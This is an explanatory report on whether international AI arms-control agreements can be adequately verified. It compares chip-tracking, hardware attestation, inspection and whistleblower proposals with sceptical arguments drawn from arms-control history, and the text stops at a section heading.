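# Verification of AI arms control: whether adequate methods can be found

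## What the verifier of an AI agreement would have to establish

In arms control, verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. AI arms control means limits that states agree to place on how they develop or use artificial intelligence, whether civilian or military. Researchers have drafted several such agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, which largely work by controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for restraint in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (cited in *Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026).

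### Why checking can decide whether states agree

Two states with leading AI programmes could end up in a race even if both would prefer mutual restraint and neither is aggressive or dishonest. Suppose each thinks a race would push it into building systems that it does not understand and may not be able to control, but thinks it would be even worse to hold back alone while the other gains an irreversible lead. Neither can see what the other's computers are doing. If one thinks the other is likely enough to cheat, it will race, and its rival will too.

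Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), described this as a general problem of states with no authority above them: policies that reward everyone when others cooperate "may bring disaster if they do not". His example was Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together eat well, but a hunter whose companions chase a hare goes hungry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), point out a further difficulty with AI. A state that takes care alone may weaken its own industry and still suffer when the other state's carelessly built system escapes control or helps terrorists.

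*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is what game theorists call a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that both sides do much better by holding back. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather cooperate if the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would rather cheat whatever the other does. The paper concludes that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. That conclusion depends on leaders seeing the danger. A government convinced that it could win the race safely and permanently would prefer to cheat, and verification would then have to expose the cheating early enough that it wouldn't be worthwhile. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race that restarts when one side breaks an agreement, and judges each type of agreement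 by how much breaking it would raise the defector's chance of winning. States have less reason to cheat on an agreement if doing so would give them only a short head start.

### Adequate verification

Governments have never demanded certainty from arms control verification. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) recounts that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax and asked for "effective verification", which would also catch small violations whose harm was political. In practice the two standards were similar. The negotiator Paul Nitze claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" when he defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate.

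Adequate verification here keeps its older meaning of checks good enough to reveal a violation that matters while there is still time to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets nearly the same standard for AI, calling for reliable warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. How early the warning must come is unsettled. A missile force takes years to build and deploy, whereas developing a leading AI model tends to take months.

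In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party showing that it complies, and the verifier is the party checking. A prover may be a government or a company, and a verifier may be a rival government or an outside body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In a treaty between two states, each would normally be both prover and verifier.

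Verification comes between monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring is gathering facts, while verification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, involves a judgement at the political level about whether a party is complying. For example, monitoring might produce a satellite photograph of a large building with unusual cooling equipment. Verification would be concluding that the building is a data centre, that its owner should have declared it, and that the omission breaks the treaty. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as sanctions, an end to chip exports, a matching breach, or in the extreme an attack. The IAEA judges compliance but refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, for enforcement. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, so a verifier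 need not always catch the forbidden act itself.

### Training, inference and chips

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them. Inference is running a finished model to answer a question, write a program or guide a machine. Developers can also change what a finished model can do by training it further, at a small fraction of the original cost. Training and inference run on the same kinds of AI chip, and the largest jobs need thousands of chips wired together in data centres. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power the chips supply, and "workload" for the job they are doing.

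Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary calculations it takes. Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, and later models have needed more. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can do roughly 10^15 such calculations a second at its peak. Ten thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of that rate would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and draw about 10 megawatts of electricity.

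Most verification proposals start from the chips because the other ingredients are harder to monitor. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, which take up almost no space, and electricity has too many other uses. Chips are physical objects that a verifier can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists further advantages: frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) requires them, large collections are detectable, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Key suppliers are also few. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one maker, ASML, of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

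The count is still incomplete. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. A verifier who knows where a chip is also may not know what it computes, let alone what the resulting model can do. The UN board judges that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party.

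### What each kind of rule would require

The simplest rule to write down is a **cap on training size**. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, four of which name a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The ten thousand chips described above would exceed the lowest cap in about three days but would need nearly eight years to reach the highest. The strictest proposal also calls for monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. To check a cap, the verifier must know the total computation that went into each model, including later rounds of training, and must be sure that none of it took place out of sight.

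Another rule might require developers to **test a model before deployment**, for example to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The verifier needs to know that the results are genuine and that the developer deploys the same model that was tested. Testing only the public product is less reliable, because it misses models that a state uses in secret, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and make the model appear safer than it is. The tests may also have to stay hidden from the prover. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons: a developer who knows the questions can train its model to pass them, and a good test of knowledge about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge.

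A **ban on automated AI research** would forbid the use of AI systems to design and run the experiments that produce better AI systems. Much of that work is inference, with models writing code and reading results, and the experiments may be many small training runs instead of one big one, so a cap on training size could miss nearly all of it. The verifier would have to learn what the models were asked to do and how their answers were used, on chips that may also be used to write ordinary software for paying customers. The ban would also be hard to draft, because it would have to define where help with programming ends and automated research begins. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, found that many of the early disputes between Washington and Moscow arose from vague treaty language.

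A chip-based approach is least suited to verifying **limits on AI weapons**. If the rule covers large models specialised for military purposes, a verifier could look for weapons data in their training material. But small models are often enough for narrow military tasks, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, and counting big data centres would not reveal them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, where inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. No comparable measurement exists for software. A drone that waits for a human order to fire can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement after the inspectors leave.

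### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues assume that the prover begins by declaring its large collections of chips and what it ran on them. A large collection has thousands of high-end chips, and a large use would occupy them for months. The verifier must then answer four questions.

1. Are the declared models and outputs what the prover says they are? A state could report a harmless training run while its chips trained something else.
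2. Do they have the properties that the rules require? A state could declare everything honestly and hope that nobody notices forbidden material in the training data, or a missing approval.
3. Is all use of the known data centres accounted for? A declared job might occupy only part of a site and leave the remainder free for a secret one.
4. Are there hidden chips, either in an undeclared data centre or scattered over many small sites?

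Later technical work has adopted this scheme. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, offers a method for answering questions 1 and 3 but does not address hidden chips.

Nuclear inspectors draw a similar distinction between whether a state's declaration is correct (questions 1 and 2) and whether it is complete (questions 3 and 4). They failed to detect an incomplete declaration in Iraq, whose clandestine weapons programme was discovered in 1991. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how IAEA safeguards had until then concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities.

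A cheating state needs to evade the verifier on only one question and will choose the one the verifier answers worst, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that question. This slightly overstates the chance, because a state could combine small evasions under several questions into one large violation. Some questions also matter more than others to a particular rule. A training cap achieves little unless the verifier can tell whether a state has hidden chips. A test before release depends first on questions 1 and 2, at least for models that the developer admits to having. The scheme does not cover weapons that run on small models, because it applies only to large-scale computing.

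### Watching from outside, going in, and asking the hardware

Wasil and colleagues sort the available methods by whose consent they need. National technical means are a state's own tools for monitoring from outside, such as satellites, heat sensors and intercepted signals, and for AI also records of electricity use, customs and large payments. They need no permission, and governments would use most of them even without a treaty. They mainly help find hidden chips, because a big data centre takes up space, draws power and gives off heat. A determined state can obscure each of these signs by building underground, putting the chips inside a power station, or releasing the heat into a large body of water. These methods also reveal little about what the chips are computing.

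Cooperative inspection exists only where an agreement provides for it. Mayhew and colleagues list the forms that past treaties used: short-notice visits to declared sites, planned visits to watch the destruction of weapons, permanent monitoring at places such as missile factories, and challenge inspections where the verifier suspects something undeclared. Inspectors under an AI treaty might count chips, visit chip factories, interview staff and review training records. Inspectors who see more may also learn more of the inspected party's secrets, which diplomats and engineers call the transparency-security trade-off.

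Hardware-based checks automate part of the inspector's work. A chip might report its location or issue an attestation, which is a signed statement of what the chip is or what it has run. A separate device might measure a data centre's power use or record the traffic between its chips. Such checks could answer questions 1 and 3 while showing people very little of the prover's secrets, but they are also the least tested. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that advanced versions built into chips would take a few years to develop and to install on enough of the world's compute. The prover's own engineers would also have physical possession of the equipment throughout. Baker and colleagues would combine hardware with human sources in six overlapping layers, so that the whole arrangement does not fail if one part does.

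### Three positions

Opinions on whether all this can work fall into three camps. The first holds that governments and researchers can find adequate methods if they put in serious effort. Harack writes that verification is "possible, but it is not trivial", and Baker and colleagues think states could become confident in it once researchers have solved a list of open problems.

The second position is that adequate verification may be impossible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gathered expert estimates of what hardware-based checks between states would require, and these ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

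According to the third, a short period of thinking provides little evidence for either conclusion, because a method may exist even if nobody comes up with it in an afternoon, and a scheme that looks sound on paper may fail against people paid to defeat it.

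## The case that workable methods can be found with serious effort

Researchers who expect verification to succeed usually start their argument with AI chips. The most capable AI depends on these scarce physical objects, so a verifier should be able to find out where they are and how they are being used. No single method of doing this is reliable, but several independent methods can cover one another's gaps. On this view, today's methods are inadequate because of engineering problems that governments could pay people to solve.

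Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), contrast AI with cyberweapons, which can be written on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. When they wrote, training an AI system of even middling importance cost at least tens of millions of dollars. They also point out that the supply of chips is finite, so each chip whose work inspectors can account for is one fewer available to a cheat. If inspectors know of a million AI chips in a country and can account for the work of 950,000, a secret project can use at most the other 50,000, plus any chips the inspectors don't know about.

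This advantage will shrink because chips are getting faster and algorithms more efficient, so a given capability needs fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could prevent violations of a fixed size for ever. They would instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap to develop.

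The argument depends most heavily on the claim that a verifier can find out what known chips are doing. Counting chips and guarding buildings require established skills, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a blog post by Harack's team, notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. If no such tools can be made to work, combining several won't help much, and one of the listed engineering problems can't be solved. The most direct evidence on this comes from early pilots of network taps and recomputation, while the reports that make the optimistic case consist of designs and expert judgement.

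### Five kinds of agreement, now and in five years

Harack and 26 co-authors reviewed the literature on cryptography, machine learning and arms control, and held informal discussions with people across those fields. They did not build or attack any of the systems they describe, and being an author did not mean agreeing with every claim. They tried to make their conclusions robust by assuming four things that would make the verifier's job harder:

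- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter as well as big ones.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same amount of compute produces much more capable AI.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Verification gets easier if any of these four assumptions proves false. However, they all concern the difficulty of the problem rather than the verifier's own tools. For example, the authors did not assume that the security hardware would turn out to be breakable, although they discuss that risk at length.

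They then considered five types of agreement. States might transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources in a joint project, prepare for AI emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. They judged whether states could verify one or two examples of each type today, and whether states could do so after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Today | After five years of serious effort |
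|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Telling another state about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Giving another state AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding | No | Maybe |
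| Regulate | Rules for data-centre computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Under the "political limits", the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. The agreements states could verify today resemble older ones, such as those on civilian nuclear energy, and mostly do not restrict anyone's AI programme. For arms control, the important change is that rules for data-centre computations, such as tests before deployment and caps on training, go from "no" to "yes". Emergency response reaches only "maybe", partly because a mechanism for shutting down a dangerous AI system could also let an adversary shut down a safe one.

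Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to prove what its chips did without handing over the data. While a data centre is working, its hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings calculated from the code, the data and the model. The strings would reveal none of this material, but they would no longer match it if the owner altered it. The verifier would keep the strings, and the owner would later take the original material to a neutral data centre that both sides had built, inspected and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the material matches the strings, run the verifier's tests on it, and release only the results.

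The commitments could come from new devices attached to the network or from "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that hides data while the chip works on it and attests to which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says confidential computing already allows this kind of proof for less sensitive work at a limited scale. For very sensitive work, states would first have to invest heavily in security.

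Harack and colleagues estimate that a "crash program" could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more compute would take one to three years of intense effort. Both estimates fit within the table's five years. New security features inside the chips would take longer. But both versions of the scheme need a neutral data centre, which does not exist yet, and they say it is not yet clear that anyone can build one. The table's "yes" is therefore a forecast that depends on building it.

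### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, published their study in the same month. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors and answer technical questions. They also tried to think of ways to defeat each method, and looked for defences.

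The proposal has six layers, each a group of similar checks that together answer the verifier's four questions, which range from whether declarations are accurate to whether hidden chips exist. In principle, any one layer could suffice if the others failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Clearest view of the computation | Flaws are hard to fix after manufacture |
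| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Engineers can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted chips rerun part of it | Engineers can add them to existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately to the verifier | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
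| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | May need no cooperation | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably circumvent the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on open problems. Chip security has a poor record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

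Taps and sensors avoid the worst of this, since engineers can design them for security instead of speed and fit them to chips already in use. But they have to infer from outside what a chip is doing. A power meter cannot measure computation exactly, so a small secret job could go undetected within its margin of error. A precise system might also need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

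The layers that rely on people could be ready much sooner. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably left out many people who built and maintained the data centres. But a government could give a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted people, and Baker and colleagues expect fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

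Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about relying on staff. They note that a state can select loyal employees, keep the forbidden work away from anyone who will meet the verifier, or threaten a potential whistleblower's family. They conclude that whistleblower programmes can help in open settings such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects. If they are right, the methods closest to ready are weak in the situations that would worry a rival most, and the case for optimism depends on hardware that does not yet work well enough.

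What makes it an optimistic case is that Baker and colleagues could describe a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, and could say what work remained. For example, researchers need to:

- prove from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job;
- detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun;
- predict how much power a declared job should use;
- design enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed.

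They recommend that developers build and pilot the tools, first-rate red teams then attack them, and manufacturers produce them in quantity only after that. Listing the problems does not show that they can be solved, but it lets outsiders test the claim that workable methods can be found by tracking which problems researchers solve and which they do not.

Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They cited $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices that would monitor chips from outside, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally. These sums are small for an industry that buys chips by the million, so the shortage of finished tools is only weak evidence that workable methods can't be found.

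### Using inspectors where the technology is missing

Governments might not have to wait for all this hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI an extreme danger and wants international limits on it.

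Their simplest example is locating chips. A chip could show its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a reply from farther away takes longer. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the replies. The authors thought this method would need two to four years. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, which would take less than a year if governments agreed to it. Keeping track of new chips would be easier still, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

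Access can also help control what the chips do. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still run finished models, but the groups could not work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors and cameras would make sure that nobody changed the cables, and the verifier would not need to see any code.

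This is an ingenious way around the hardest problem, because inspectors who limit what the chips can do don't have to find out what the chips are doing. But the limits might prevent models from handling images and video, and might stop working if training methods change. They would also do little to enforce a ban on automated AI research, since much of that work might fit inside one group of chips.

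Harack and colleagues also think it would be infeasible for people to inspect millions of chips in full at frequent intervals. They would instead have inspectors check a data centre at the start, return after repairs or when the verifier is suspicious, and make random visits. They add that an inspector walking through a data centre would see little that is secret, which makes such visits easier for a government to accept.

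Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many of their methods and estimated how long each would take to design and introduce. "High" feasibility means they knew of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means a method is either politically intractable or a very difficult technical project.

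They rated three methods "high": a register of chips and their owners, estimated at under a year; jointly monitored entrances and perimeters, at under two years; and seals and other measures that reveal tampering with a chip, at one to five years. A secure processor fitted beside each AI chip to report its location might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building comparable security into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years.

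All of these estimates assume strong political commitment, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. A "high" rating therefore means that engineers know roughly how to do something, not that governments are likely to do it. The estimates also assume an adversary willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Most of the methods surveyed were not ready and needed years of research.

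MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, notes some changes since the report appeared. Companies have begun to sell more chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient at training large models, but a determined state might use them anyway, so a verifier could not safely ignore them. Tests of AI models' abilities have also fallen further behind the models. Better hardware might prove that a test result is genuine, but that would be of limited value if the test misses a dangerous ability.

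MIRI still says that chips need better protection against tampering before they can reliably report their location. This is weak evidence about progress, because its post mainly summarises a 2024 paper. But it suggests that the two to four years should be counted from whenever serious work begins, not from 2024. The clearest advance since 2024 is theoretical, in the more detailed designs that Harack's and Baker's teams published in 2025.

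The three reports reach similar conclusions, but they were not written independently. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND reports, and all three teams thank members of the others for their help. The reports' agreement therefore does not rule out a shared mistaken assumption.

### How much overlapping checks add

Suppose three independent checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a certain violation. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. Harack and colleagues give a similar example, in which a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of defeating one check and a 5 per cent chance of defeating another. If the checks are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 per cent.

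Combining checks raises the chance of detection only if they all apply to the same violation. Suppose there are three checks, each with a 50 per cent chance of catching the violations it covers. If two examine declared training runs and only the third looks for hidden data centres, a state that builds a hidden data centre still has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to be able to answer all four of its questions from every layer of checks.

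The checks must also fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the cheat knows a trick that defeats all three checks, and each check catches the violation half the time overall. Each check must then catch it 62.5 per cent of the time when the cheat knows no such trick, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. In those cases, all three miss it about 5 per cent of the time (0.375 × 0.375 × 0.375). The overall chance of detection is therefore 0.8 × 0.95, or about 76 per cent.

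| Chance of a trick that defeats every check | Three checks catch the violation | Six checks catch the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 98% |
| 20% | 76% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If there is a 20 per cent chance that all the checks fail together, adding more of them cannot raise the chance of detection above 80 per cent. If each check fails half the time and they always fail together, several checks detect no more than one would. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly accuses an honest state 5 per cent of the time, the state has a 14 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. These figures are only illustrations, as nobody has measured how often the proposed checks would fail, separately or together.

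Taps, sensors and the chips' built-in security might all fail together. Taps and sensors would both rely on seals, cameras and inspections to stop the prover from interfering with them, and both would probably send their data to computers that the two sides have agreed to trust. A state that could secretly open the enclosures might defeat both. It might also tamper with the chips' built-in security, because the chips are in its own buildings. Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a capable state undermines every kind of hardware-based control.

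Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that chips designed to refuse forbidden work would give some protection against secret data centres only if the verifier had first found the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips, by other means. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and recruited informants all rely on people, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three at once.

The six layers may therefore behave more like two groups, one based on hardware and the other on people. Failures are less likely to spread between the groups than within them, and each group can protect the other. A state that wants to tamper with its chips needs engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. A verifier that already has two devices in the same enclosure would probably gain more from a good whistleblower programme than from a third device.

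## The case that adequate verification may be impossible

Sceptics doubt that more engineering would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible" in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Their reasons are that companies keep their models secret, China would cheat, and nobody could inspect or cap the chips, models, engineers and electricity on which AI depends.

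Some of these reasons do not show that adequate verification is impossible. States want verification because a rival may intend to cheat, and that intention does not mean verification would fail. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, which was a failure of enforcement rather than verification.

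Someone who calls verification impossible may mean any of three things:

- No technical method can work. A competent cheat could defeat any check, however much access the verifier had.
- No method can work at a price that states would accept. Good checks may exist, but they would expose too many secrets or cost too much.
- No method can work in time. Engineers would finish the checks too late, or the checks would detect a violation only after the harm was done.

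If adequate verification is technically impossible, no treaty can rely on it. Objections about cost or timing are less conclusive, because a better design might be less expensive, and a method that won't be ready for a treaty next year might be ready for one in five years.

### Copying a model

A missile treaty can require each side to cut up its missiles in front of inspectors. Deleting an AI model in front of them would achieve little, because the owner might have kept a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Model weights are data, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a set of data.

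Running the copy still takes chips. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 25 H100s, but an owner who compressed them to a quarter of their size would need only seven. Even the strictest proposal to monitor chips would not cover a cluster that small. A rule against possessing a model that already exists is therefore close to technically impossible to verify.

Copying is less of a threat to rules on making new models, because there is nothing worth copying until training has produced it. Partly for this reason, a verifier would do better to watch chips and training than finished models, and Harack and colleagues also favour agreements on these early stages. But the verifier must then catch a violation before the training ends. Daley (2026), an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, warns in *Proving the Negative* that a system that detects a forbidden run only after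 someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Daley would have chips report during training. The parties would also need a quick way to challenge each other, and penalties agreed in advance.

### The same chips for every job

The same engineers can use the same chips to train a military model or a translation model. Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given job and the result does not show which chip did it. Satellites therefore cannot show whether the work inside a data centre follows the rules.

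Spies sometimes learn more, but they can lose their access when security improves, one side may have better spies than the other, and a government that publishes what it knows may expose its source. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside cannot, on its own, verify detailed rules on AI.

Dodge and Hochberg extend the point to finished models. On a single day, one model might prepare a lawyer's arguments, write scam emails and help design a protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory". (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section of their essay containing this argument.) Their argument is a good reason not to count models as if they were missiles. But a verifier might instead check records of what the chips did, which the essay does not discuss.

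The verifier could test such records in a neutral data centre with the prover's cooperation, as Harack and colleagues propose. A cheat might split one large job into many small ones that each look innocent. Harack and colleagues answer that the verifier could test small jobs at random. Suppose a forbidden training run consists of 1,000 small jobs, and the verifier examines 1 per cent of all jobs. If the examiners always recognise a piece of the forbidden run, the chance that they miss the whole run is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If they recognise only one piece in ten, the run goes undetected about 37 per cent of the time, and if they never recognise a piece, sampling cannot detect the run.

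The fact that all jobs use the same chips therefore makes verification technically impossible only if a cheat can disguise nearly every piece of a forbidden job from someone who has the records. Dodge and Hochberg offer no evidence that a cheat can do this.

### Proving a negative

A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, just as it can show that it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one, but showing that it lacks a capability is much harder. Harack and colleagues point out that a government could give a convincing account of what one research team is doing without showing that no other team is doing forbidden work. The government could also outlaw the work, and even prosecute violators, while secretly ordering exceptions.

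Complete proof of compliance is impossible because it would require searching everywhere a violation could be hidden, and no verifier can search a whole country. The same is true for chemical and nuclear weapons, yet governments have signed treaties on both. Adequate verification does not require complete proof. Daley accepts that "We will not prove the negative" and asks only that states be able to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

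Verifiers can still limit secret work by accounting for as many chips as possible. A state that made its own chips in secret would undermine this accounting. But Harack and colleagues note that money and skilled people committed to known chip production cannot also be used for secret production, so a verifier could roughly estimate how many chips might be missing.

### Signs visible from outside

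Software has no equivalent of a missile silo, which analysts can count in satellite photographs. But long-range missiles were not always so easy to identify. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on them in 1964. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

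By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had become more distinct. Space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites with a lot of supporting equipment, while the military had moved its missiles into hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the changes in the rockets, and much less to better satellites.

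Designers could also deliberately make AI hardware easier to tell apart. MIRI's proposal to wire chips into small groups with slow links between them would give a data centre a layout that an inspector could recognise and that would be poorly suited to large training runs. Engineering might therefore reduce the difficulty caused by the lack of an outward sign, at least for some rules.

Satellites were fairly easy to identify in the 1960s, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless.

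### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Vaynman and Volpe, two American political scientists, use these cases to support a general theory of why states can limit some technologies and not others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they look at how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, the verifier has to inspect more closely, and if the technology is also widely integrated, closer inspection exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

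| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements (cyberweapons, recent drones) |

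They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which they divided into periods, making 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported it, one moderately supported it, and five neither supported nor contradicted it. Five of the 29 cases fell in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". The table below applies their six factors to large AI models. The first four concern how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and the last two how widely the technology spreads.

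| Factor | Arms control is harder when | Large AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical features | Military and civilian versions look alike | Same chips and buildings, although big sites are visible |
| Development | Both versions take the same route | Both can start from the same general model |
| Deployment | Both appear in similar places | Often similar data centres, although some military networks are separate |
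| Speed of conversion | Civilian versions quickly become military ones | Further training is cheap, and new instructions may be enough |
| Range of uses | The technology has many uses | Office work, research, intelligence, planning and weapons |
| Cost of each extra unit | It is low | Copies cost almost nothing, although training and chips are expensive |

AI does badly on nearly every factor. The features that most help a verifier are the size of the data centres and the cost of the chips, and the optimists rely on these same features.

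The theory is good evidence that AI verification will be difficult, but weaker evidence that it's impossible. Five cases are not many, and Vaynman and Volpe list no failed negotiations for one of them, motor vehicles. They also left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons or improve their performance, such as microprocessors and electricity. General-purpose AI resembles these at least as much as it resembles a missile. They explain that states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of treaties on them may not show that verification was the problem. States might gain a great deal from limiting AI.

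Harack and colleagues respond more directly that Vaynman and Volpe did not consider methods that check compliance without revealing the underlying data. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, a widely used technology is hard to control because inspectors see too much. If a neutral data centre released only the result of a test, it would matter much less how many other uses the chips had. The theory therefore depends mainly on how much inspections reveal, and it would be much weaker if such a data centre worked.

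### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

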